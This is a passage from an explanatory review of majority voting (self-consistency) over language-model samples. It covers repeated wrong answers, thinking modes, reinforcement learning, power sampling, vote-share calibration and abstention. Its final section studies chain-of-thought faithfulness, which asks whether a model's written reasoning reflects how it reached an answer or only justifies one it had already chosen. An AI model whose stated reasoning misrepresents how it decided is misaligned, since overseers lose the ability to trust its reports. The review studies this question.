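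Bahuguna tested a practical rule that needs no answer key. It draws eight samples, returns their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as always voting over 64, while using an average of 40 and 46 samples respectively. Bahuguna says it is unknown why the rule didn't raise accuracy. Part of the reason is probably that it returns the winner of a vote whether it stops early or continues, so it will usually be wrong on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

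The study provides little evidence about current reasoning models. Bahuguna tried to include three, but one was unavailable through the online service and the other two too often ran out of tokens before answering. One of those two, Qwen3.5-9B, gave no answers within a limit of 4,096 tokens.

### Multiple choice and open-ended mathematics

Voting can lower accuracy more on multiple-choice questions because a model that guesses is right more often. On a four-option question, blind guessing is 25% accurate, but voting over many samples can reduce that to zero if the model slightly favors one wrong option. If the answer could be any number, a model that knows equally little might be right only 1% of the time, so voting can lower its accuracy by only one percentage point.

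On the MATH samples, voting raised average accuracy even though the most common answer was often wrong. Llama-3-70B's most common answer was wrong on about 40% of the problems, but accuracy rose from 48% with one sample to about 60% with voting. Llama-3-8B's was wrong on 57%, and accuracy rose from 27% to 43%. Feng and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, fit this pattern too, since accuracy often rose and then fell on multiple-choice tests but kept rising on free-response ones.

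GPQA's wrong options are meant to be plausible, and Bahuguna suggests that this makes a single wrong answer more likely to dominate the vote. A free-response question doesn't list plausible wrong answers, so a model's wrong votes are more likely to scatter across different answers.

Lucky guesses make coverage a poor measure on multiple-choice tests. A model that guessed at random among four options would cover 99% of the questions with 16 samples, but its voting accuracy would stay at 25%. Li and Li report that Qwen3.5-27B had 84.5% coverage and 75.5% voting accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but the gap doesn't mean that the model knew the answers to another 9% of the questions.

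Even on open-ended problems, a model can strongly favour one wrong answer. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with five trials per problem. They took votes over as many as 30 solutions, and human experts marked a result correct only if its reasoning was also valid. Accuracy on Problems 1 and 5 rose and then levelled off. On Problem 3, the model gave the wrong answer 2 more often than the correct answer 4, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of votes increased. Beyond 15 votes, this fall lowered the average accuracy over all three problems.

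Five trials on one problem are too few to show how often this happens. In a separate comparison on Problem 3, a single solution and a vote over 15 were each right in one trial out of five, so even the size of the decline is uncertain. Yu and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.1, at which samples vary less than at the usual 0.7. A higher temperature might have changed how often the model gave each answer, but voting over enough samples would still have failed if 2 remained more likely than 4.

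## Do reasoning models repeat the same wrong answers?

On one Olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same wrong answer, 2, so often that adding votes lowered its accuracy. If reasoning models repeat their mistakes more than other models do, voting should help them less, because it works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Testing this requires measuring how often wrong answers match.

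### Measuring repeated errors

Althoubi (2026), in the single-author preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a "collision index", which is the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick two different wrong samples in order, and the numerator is the number of those picks in which both samples give the same answer. Suppose that out of eight samples for the egg problem, three give the correct answer, 18, and five are wrong.

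| Wrong answers | Matching pairs, out of 10 | Collision index | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26, 14, 32, 9, 36 | 0 | 0 | 18 wins, 3 to 1 |
| 26, 26, 14, 14, 32 | 2 | 0.2 | 18 wins, 3 to 2 |
| 26, 26, 26, 14, 32 | 3 | 0.3 | Tie, 3 to 3 |
| 26, 26, 26, 26, 14 | 6 | 0.6 | 26 wins, 4 to 3 |
| 26, 26, 26, 26, 26 | 10 | 1 | 26 wins, 5 to 3 |

The model is right three times out of eight in every row, so the result changes only with how often it repeats its errors. Calculating the index requires at least two wrong samples, and its value depends on the type of question. On a GPQA-Diamond question, two wrong answers would match a third of the time if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, while on an open-ended question they might almost never match.

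### Thinking switched on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training data, size and much else, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because a setting turns their long "thinking" on or off without changing their parameters. Althoubi ran the 8B and 32B versions both ways on 1,171 questions from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the AMC, the easier contests that lead to AIME. Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 0.6.

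Turning thinking off shortens the reasoning but doesn't remove it. The 8B model still wrote about 1,200 tokens per answer on MATH-500, compared with 5,251 when thinking was on.

| Test | Model | All questions, off | All questions, on | Shared questions, off | Shared questions, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.453 |
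| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.130 | 0.263 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.099 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.139 | 0.274 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.642 | 0.771 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 0.649 | 0.746 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.620 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 0.678 | 0.766 |

With thinking on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. But the two modes get different questions wrong. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 questions with thinking off and to only 25 with it on, and those 25 might be questions where one particular mistake is especially likely. The last two columns therefore include only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine remaining comparisons, by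 a median of 0.124. Althoubi left out the tenth because only seven questions qualified.

The evidence is mainly that all ten comparisons show a rise. If thinking had no effect and the comparisons were independent, that would happen only once in 1,024 tries. They aren't fully independent, since they involve two related models and the same questions. The individual differences are also uncertain, and the 95% interval excludes zero in only three of the nine comparisons on shared questions.

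Thinking also reduced the number of different answers the 8B model gave across MATH-500, from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence of repetition, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong answers to add to the count.

Althoubi also tested two reasoning models from the Olmo-3 family and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. On MATH-500, all four reasoning models (counting Qwen3 with thinking on) had a collision index of at least 0.480, and the other four had one of 0.441 or below. The two groups' ranges overlapped slightly on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

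Longer reasoning may not always make a model repeat the same answers more often. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

### Why voting still removed a similar share of errors

On MATH-500, majority voting over eight samples raised the 8B model's accuracy by 5.0 points with thinking off and by 1.6 points with it on. However, the model made about three times as many errors with thinking off. The table gives the share of errors that voting removed for both Qwen3 models. Althoubi's baseline is one sample per question. The last column recalculates the share using the average accuracy of all eight samples, which the paper also reports.

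| Model | Thinking | One sample | Eight votes | Share of error removed | Share, from the eight-sample average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 32% | 32% |
| 8B | On | 94.8% | 96.4% | 31% | 16% |
| 32B | Off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 30% | 27% |
| 32B | On | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% | 26% |

Averaged over all eight models, voting removed 25.0% of the reasoning group's errors and 24.9% of the other group's. This close agreement is partly luck, because so few errors remain with thinking on that a handful of questions can change the share a lot, as the 8B model's two figures show. On the other four tests combined, voting removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the other models'.

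The extra collisions did less damage than they might have because thinking also left fewer questions on which they could affect the vote. When at least half of the eight samples are correct, the vote is almost always right, however the errors are distributed. Repeated errors matter on questions with three or fewer correct samples, which Althoubi calls the "danger zone". Thinking reduced this zone from an average of 36.9% of questions to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The reduction was much larger on open-ended mathematics (a factor of 3.4 to 6.5) than on multiple choice (1.4 to 1.6).

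Repetition did seem to hurt on questions with one to three correct samples. The 8B model's vote was right on 13.0% of them with thinking off and 6.7% with it on. For the 32B model, the figures were 20.1% and 14.9%. There were too few of these questions to be sure of the difference. Weighting votes by the model's confidence, which a later section covers, didn't recover the loss.

But the vote failed on most of these questions in either mode, so repeating wrong answers could turn only a few correct results into wrong ones. The size of the danger zone mattered more. For the 8B model on MATH-500, thinking reduced the single-sample error by a factor of 3.0, the danger zone by 3.4 and the error after voting by 2.9. Because these factors are similar, voting removed a similar share of the errors with and without thinking.

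Thinking was also a better use of tokens than voting on this test. With thinking on, one sample from the 8B model used about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. Eight samples with thinking off used about 9,600 tokens, and their vote was right 89.4% of the time.

The on-off comparison covers two sizes of one model family, and Althoubi took only eight samples per question. Repetition could reduce accuracy more in a larger vote, because extra samples make a wrong answer more likely to win on questions where it is slightly more probable than the correct one.

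Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, report a similar pattern with 20 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. For questions where the vote was wrong, they measured the fraction of wrong samples that gave the most common wrong answer. On many of these questions, all the wrong samples gave the same answer, and the fraction was higher for larger models and for reasoning-oriented ones. Selecting only questions where the vote failed exaggerates this agreement, since votes tend to fail where one wrong answer dominates, but it may not explain the differences between models.

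Separate chains may reach the same wrong answer because the model already leans towards it before reasoning. In another experiment, Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer, then asked again with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model repeated it after reasoning 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 62% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

### Reinforcement learning and the range of answers

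Althoubi's experiment can't show how reinforcement learning changes a model's answers, because both modes use the same trained parameters. Showing this requires comparing a model before and after that training. Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually has the model answer each training question several times, then makes responses with correct final answers more likely.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base in this way. They counted the different final answers that appeared during training and compared them with those in the same number of samples from each original model. The models in training gave fewer different answers, even to questions they hadn't yet solved. Those questions gave the training nothing to reward, because every response scored zero and none was better than the group average.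 Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spreads from questions the model can solve to those it can't.

Given the same number of samples, the original models also eventually solved more of the training questions than the models in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar reversal for Qwen3-14B on a test of only 30 problems. Reinforcement learning raised single-sample accuracy by 2.1 points and coverage with 4 to 16 samples by about 4.8 points, but the original model had higher coverage with 64 samples.

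Lower coverage doesn't necessarily hurt a vote. If training eliminates a correct answer that had a 1% probability, coverage falls, but that answer would almost never have won. Training harms a large vote only when it makes a wrong answer more likely than the correct one. Voting still helped R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained only by reinforcement learning.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning does not narrow a model's output in general. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) compared Qwen3-14B's uncertainty about each next token before and after this training. More than 86% of the tokens in the most uncertain fifth stayed in that group, and the tokens that were most uncertain at first tended to become more so. But a model can vary its wording and still reach the same answer every time. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites earlier findings that token uncertainty and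 variety in answers need not change together under this kind of training.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) points out that answer counts can't distinguish a model that never tries a valid approach from one that tries it but makes a mistake carrying it out.

The narrowing may be avoidable. Song and colleagues added a penalty for answers that repeat within a batch of samples, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and variety. Their main results measure coverage with up to 32 samples, so they don't show whether majority voting would improve. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead changes the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, found that training helped more on problems with varied wrong answers than on problems with one repeated error.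 Their method adjusts the training signal for wrong responses according to how varied those responses are.

### Scattering errors on purpose

Changing the input can make a model's wrong answers vary more across samples without retraining. In the word-sorting experiment described earlier, shuffling the list before each response raised majority-vote accuracy by 21.1 points, while single-sample accuracy barely changed. When Li and Li repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on 384 new lists, shuffling raised majority-vote accuracy from 59.6% to 74.2%, again with little change in single-sample accuracy.

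For each new list, they also found the most common wrong answer among eight ordinary responses. That answer made up 14.7% of the next eight ordinary responses on average, but only 6.9% of eight responses to shuffled lists.

Shuffling helped the smaller Qwen3.5-2B less, raising the accuracy of its majority vote from 65.6% to 72.3% on the original 256 lists. Its wrong answers seldom matched even without shuffling. Without shuffling, the 2B model's vote was more accurate than the 4B model's (65.6% against 57.4%), although the 4B model's single samples were right 12 percentage points more often. The difference between the votes could be due to chance, but it shows how repeated errors might cancel out a better model's advantage.

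The method has helped much less on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the options on MMLU-Pro raised the vote's accuracy by 6.3 points in one set of 256 questions, 2.6 in a set of 384 and 0.3 in a set of 768, and the last two results are consistent with no gain. Shuffling still lowered the collision index by 0.089 in the set of 384. Perhaps a new order removes mistakes caused by the old one but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

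A lower collision index isn't always better, either. On the shuffled word lists, Li and Li discarded every response that didn't contain exactly the right words. This raised the vote's accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2%, but it also raised the collision index by 0.24. The filter removed 85% of the wrong votes. The remaining ones were more alike, but there were too few of them to win as often.

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to vary the samples. Li and Li compared temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 on three tasks, without shuffling.

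| Task | Vote at 0.7 | Vote at 1.0 | Single sample at 0.7 | Single sample at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 59.6% | 76.6% | 33.4% | 36.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.7% | 74.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Shortest path through a network | 92.4% | 85.2% | 43.0% | 33.6% |

The higher temperature helped word sorting about as much as shuffling did, but it also made single samples more accurate, so the gain may not come entirely from wrong answers being more varied. On the shortest-path task, the higher temperature increased the share of unusable responses from 55.6% to 65.1% and made the majority vote less accurate.

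In Wang and colleagues' 2022 experiments, reordering the worked examples in the prompt helped less on its own than ordinary sampling did. Li and Li combined shuffled inputs with random sampling, which may be why their gain was larger.

Another option is to combine different models. Suppose two models each give the correct answer with probability 0.40, but one gives the wrong answer 14 with probability 0.50 and the other gives the wrong answer 26 with probability 0.50. A vote over many samples from either model alone would choose the wrong answer. If half of the samples come from each model, 14 and 26 each have a probability of about 0.25, so the correct answer wins with 0.40.

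Shen and Yao use this idea in a method that queries three other models when the main model's final answer differs from one it was confident in partway through its reasoning. Average accuracy over seven tests rose by 3.05 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.45 points for Qwen3-8B compared with one full chain of thought. The other models included DeepSeek-v4-Flash and the 70B version of Llama-3.3, so some of the gain may come from their greater ability rather than from their making different errors.

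### Sharpened sampling

Some methods instead concentrate probability on the responses a model already favors. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete response to a power α above 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This sharpens the distribution over whole responses, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution for each token separately.

This can make single samples more accurate but the majority vote less accurate. Suppose three different chains lead to the correct answer, 18, while the most likely single chain leads to 26. The table shows the effect of squaring the probabilities (α = 2).

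| Final answer | Chains and their probabilities | Total before | Sum of squares | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (correct) | Three at 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.40 |
| 26 | One at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.53 |
| 50 other wrong answers | One each at 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

Squaring the probabilities raises the accuracy of a single sample from 30% to 40%. But the wrong answer, 26, is now more likely than the correct answer, 18, so a large vote will be wrong where it used to be right. Squaring favors an answer with one likely chain over an answer whose probability is divided among several.

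*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports this pattern in one setting. With α = 4, the average probability of a correct answer rose from 0.433 to 0.464, while its average margin over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

The tests covered three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks, with eight samples per question. Power weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations. The largest drop was for Nemotron-4B on LiveAoPSBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 34.1% with an ordinary vote to 15.7%, below the 21.5% of a single sample. Both gains were on programming problems, where a method based on similarity between responses replaced the count of votes.

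For these tests, Yang and colleagues reweighted the original eight samples instead of drawing new ones from the sharpened distribution. They multiplied each vote by the response's probability cubed, which corresponds to α = 4. With so few samples, one very likely response can outweigh the other seven, so the losses may partly reflect the small pool. In a separate check on 1,118 questions, repeated power sampling and a weighted vote chose the same answer 99.55% of the time. But the responses in that weighted vote came from a power-sampling run, so it's still unclear whether reweighting eight ordinary samples would match repeated power sampling.

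## Does a larger vote share mean the answer is more likely right?

On most tests, answers with a larger vote share are more likely to be right, but an answer with a 90% share often has much less than a 90% chance of being right. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K the vote share, the fraction of samples that agree with the winning answer, was highly correlated with accuracy. They proposed using it as an estimate of uncertainty, so that users could treat a low share as a sign that the model probably can't answer the question reliably. Calculating the share requires no extra samples and no access to the model's internals. But a model that repeats the same mistake across samples also produces a high vote share, and Qwen3 did this more often with thinking switched on.

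### Ranking and calibration

A useful confidence score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

To be read as probabilities, vote shares also need to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the answers with a 90% vote share are right. Vote shares can rank answers perfectly without being calibrated. Suppose a model gets five questions right, each with a vote share of 95%, and five wrong, each with a share of 85%. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the shares average 90%, so someone who read them as probabilities would expect nine right answers instead of five.

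The usual summary of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. It groups answers with similar vote shares, takes the gap between the average share and the fraction right in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. Here it is

$$0.5 \times |0.95 - 1| + 0.5 \times |0.85 - 0| = 0.45$$

Vote shares can also be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If all ten answers had a share of 70% and seven were right, the calibration error would be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because every answer would have the same share.

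Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. In the first example, checking a few answers against a key would show that answers at 95% are right and those at 85% are wrong. Relabelling the percentages this way cannot help in the second example.

The correction may not carry over to another model, though. Althoubi fitted a confidence score that combined vote share with five other signals on one model family and applied it to another. In five of six pairings, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, close to the 0.819 to 0.870 for scores fitted and applied on the same family. Calibration transferred less well. A score fitted on Gemma-3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3.

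### How well vote share ranks answers

Vote share has some of its best results in Althoubi's eight-sample experiments. The table shows its AUROC for the two Qwen3 models on MATH-500 alone and on AIME, AMC, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro combined.

| Model | Thinking | MATH-500 | Other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.952 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.918 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.956 | 0.893 |
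| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.939 | 0.830 |

Vote share ranked answers slightly less well with thinking on, as one would expect if thinking makes wrong answers agree more. The evidence for this difference is weak, because vote share did better with thinking off on only three of the five tests taken separately, and the pattern disappeared when Althoubi compared all the reasoning models with all the others.

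The combined score used vote share along with measures such as response length and the probability of the answer's tokens. On the four tests not used to fit it, its AUROC was on average no better than that of vote share alone.

The weakest results came from GPQA-Diamond, where AUROC ranged from 0.605 to 0.800 across eight models. This is partly because some right answers on a multiple-choice test are lucky guesses.

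### The limit set by lucky guesses

When a model guesses, its samples may scatter, so a low vote share can reveal that it is guessing. But nothing in its output can reveal whether the guess was lucky. Althoubi turns this into an upper limit on AUROC. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If its accuracy is a and a blind guess is right with probability c, then

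$$a = K + (1-K)c, \qquad K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The fraction of its right answers that are lucky guesses is L = (1 − K)c/a. At best, a signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but it can rank the lucky guesses only at chance. The limit is therefore

$$(1-L) \times 1 + L \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{L}{2}$$

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable GPQA-Diamond answers. With four options, c is 0.25, so the formula implies that only 18% of the answers were right without guessing and that 53% of the right answers were lucky guesses. The limit on AUROC is then 0.735, so the observed 0.605 looks less like a failure of vote share.

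Guessing explains much less on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. The limits there were 0.980 to 0.992, while the observed values were 0.723 to 0.868. Repeated wrong answers are a more likely cause of that gap.

The limit also depends on the assumption that the model either knows the answer or guesses. If it holds firm misconceptions, it does worse than guessing on some questions, so more of its right answers must come from knowledge than the formula implies, and the true limit would be higher. All 16 combinations of model and test that Althoubi checked stayed below the calculated limit, by at least 0.094.

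### High agreement on difficult questions

The largest test of vote share as a confidence score had less favourable results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students collected for a graduate computer science assignment. Each student compared GPT-4.1 nano with mini, mini with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. They used questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Several students usually ran the same question, so Ding could check whether errors recurred.

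Vote share predicted whether the winning answer was right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, with 0 for no relation and normally 1 for a perfect match. These figures are somewhat better than they look, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. If a fraction a of the answers are right and few vote shares tie, the correlation ρ is related to AUROC by

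$$\text{AUROC} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{3a(1-a)}}\right)$$

The lowest correlation, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest, for mini on AIME, to about 0.87. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same data and report AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.85.

Calibration was poor. The table shows Ding's GPQA-Diamond results, where each entry is one student's set of 50 samples for one question.

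| Model | Chain-of-thought prompt | Average vote share | Accuracy of the vote | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | No | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 80% | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other most, but high agreement barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its vote was wrong in 52% of all entries and in 48% of those with at least 80% agreement (95% interval 40% to 56%). On the same questions, mini's vote was wrong 48% of the time overall and 36% of the time at high agreement.

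The 48% figure comes from prompts that didn't ask for a chain of thought, so it doesn't describe self-consistency as Wang and colleagues defined it. For mini, a chain-of-thought prompt cut the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. None of the three models is a reasoning model. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding also notes that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make the models look more confidently wrong than they are.

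Because the version numbers were missing, Ding reran the comparison with known versions, a fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had a higher average vote share than mini (89% against 82%), although both were right 48% of the time. The differences in calibration error and rank correlation were in the same direction as before but could be due to chance.

A smaller test with Claude models on 48 GPQA questions gave a similar result. For 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Overall accuracy was 58% for Opus and 63% for Sonnet, a difference of about two questions. The test is weak support because it used only ten samples per question and had no control over temperature.

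Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions may come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, mini's winning answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%, but position bias alone doesn't easily explain this, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffling. With 48 questions, part of the drop may be due to chance.

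### Errors that appear in every sample

Errors are hardest to detect when all the samples agree. For 28% of the GPQA questions that students gave to GPT-4.1, every student who ran the question got a wrong answer with high agreement among the samples. On two questions whose listed answer was B, every student's samples unanimously chose C across several of the models and prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a steady preference for one wrong answer is enough to explain such agreement. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from the other students' runs, then simulated independent votes from those preferences. On GPQA-Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement observed in GPT-4.1-family votes with a wrong winner. On AIME it reproduced 59% to 78%, and differences between runs, perhaps from the students' different prompts, could account for the rest.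 With five open models under one fixed procedure, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Repeating a vote that went wrong will therefore usually give the same wrong winner with a similar share.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies these unanimous errors. According to Althoubi, it used 15 samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the greedy response and all were wrong. Larger models made these errors as often as smaller ones, or more often. Four error-detection methods all performed poorly on them, including methods that don't rely on agreement.

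One agreement-based method, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Its AUROC was 0.461 on unanimous errors and 0.882 on other errors. A score based purely on agreement can't have an AUROC above 0.5 on unanimous errors, because each of these errors already has the best possible score and a right answer can at most tie with it. A tie counts as half a win, so if 92% of the right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.46.

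More samples help only when the model has some chance of answering differently. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.8, five samples will all agree on it 33% of the time, but 15 samples will do so only 3.5% of the time. If the probability is 0.999, the samples will nearly always all agree on the wrong answer in both cases.

A second model can provide another check, because models often make different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports better error detection with a probe that also uses the internal state of a second model. But two models can make the same mistake. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 GPQA questions they both got wrong, while about five would be expected from their usual choices of letter. The pattern was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not statistically significant for Opus 4.7.

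Wang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on the answers that win the vote, and test-time reinforcement learning now rewards a model for matching the most common answer among its own samples. Wrong answers that win the vote can therefore also become training labels.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

With enough votes, it is possible to prove with high confidence which answer is modal. Unanimous votes provide a simple case. An answer that isn't modal has at least one rival that is more likely, so its own probability is below one half. The chance that n samples unanimously give a non-modal answer is therefore at most

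$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For ten samples this is about 0.1%.

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to votes that aren't unanimous. It bounds the chance that the winning answer differs from the modal one, and some of its bounds hold however often the user checks the count. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if someone checks after every vote and stops at a favourable moment. The paper's method, the Martingale Majority Certificate, tracks the observed margin and issues a certificate once the evidence is strong enough. *CITE* (ICML 2026) gives a similar guarantee for one answer chosen in advance, even when the full list of possible answers is unknown.

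Neither method certifies that the answer is correct, and *CITE* states this explicitly in its abstract. On the GPQA questions where all 50 samples chose C, the chance of such a result if C weren't modal is less than one in a quadrillion, but the correct answer in the key is B. The guarantee also applies only to the prompt and settings that produced the samples, since a different prompt can have a different modal answer.

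A guarantee about correctness needs information from outside the vote, such as the model's record on similar questions with known answers.

### Answering only when enough samples agree

Vote share can still be useful for deciding when not to answer. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, return the winning answer only if it has at least k of the n votes. They track three quantities:

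- *Yield* is the share of questions that get an answer.
- *Trust* is the share of those answers that are right.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that get a right answer, so it equals yield times trust.

In Ding's results for mini with a chain-of-thought prompt, yield is 100% and trust and accuracy are both 58% when there is no threshold. An 80% agreement threshold raises trust to 72% but lowers yield to 59% and accuracy to about 42%.

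Raising the threshold can never increase accuracy or yield, because it only removes answers. Trust usually rises, but this isn't guaranteed either. Suppose the correct answer to a question has probability 0.60 and its strongest rival has 0.20. If five samples unanimously choose one of these two, the choice is right with probability

$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.2^5} = 99.6\%$$

If the correct answer has probability 0.30 and the rival has 0.45, the same calculation gives 11.6%. A strict threshold favours the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct.

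Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues describe this with two properties of a question. "Bewilderment" is the probability that the model gives one of many scattered wrong answers, like people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. "Deceptiveness" is the leading wrong answer's share of the remaining probability. In the last example, bewilderment is 0.25 and deceptiveness is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Bewilderment lowers the vote share, so a threshold on vote share can catch it. When deceptiveness is above 0.5, a vote over enough samples returns the leading wrong answer, no matter how much the other answers scatter.

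Researchers tested vote-share thresholds on arithmetic with 50 samples from Llama-3-70B, which they told to give only the final number. Stricter thresholds raised trust from 0.61 to 0.88 on multiplication and from 0.48 to 0.65 on expressions with several operations, although voting didn't improve accuracy. When the model could show its work, voting improved accuracy and thresholds raised trust further.

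They also asked Llama-3-8B to extract three heart measurements from the reports of 500 surgical patients. Voting left accuracy at 94% on one measurement and raised it from 85% to 89% on another and from 70% to 74% on the third. Accepting only answers above a minimum vote share improved reliability more clearly. Abstention suits this task because a person can read the reports that the system leaves unanswered.

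The best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. An 80% vote share may not mean an 80% chance of being right, because vote shares are often badly calibrated. Choosing the threshold therefore requires testing on questions with known answers, preferably with the same model and kind of task.

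Sending uncertain questions to a larger model doesn't necessarily help. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement questions up from nano to mini to GPT-4.1. At best it was right 36% of the time, compared with 40% for always using mini, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on the difficult questions it received. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling, which cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate.

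### Does voting make the reasoning more faithful?

A high vote share also gives little information about the reasoning behind the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, rather than justifying one it had already chosen. In the single-author preprint *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (January 2026), Mehta tested whether voting improves faithfulness as well as accuracy. The experiment used 100 GSM8K problems, four models, and 1, 5 or 20 samples at a temperature of 0.7.

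Mehta measured faithfulness by asking the model for the final number without any reasoning. If this matched the answer from the chain of thought, the chain scored 0, since the model apparently didn't need it. If the answers differed, the chain scored 1. This measure is rough because a model might do the same calculation without writing it out, and a chain that turns a right answer into a wrong one still counts as faithful.

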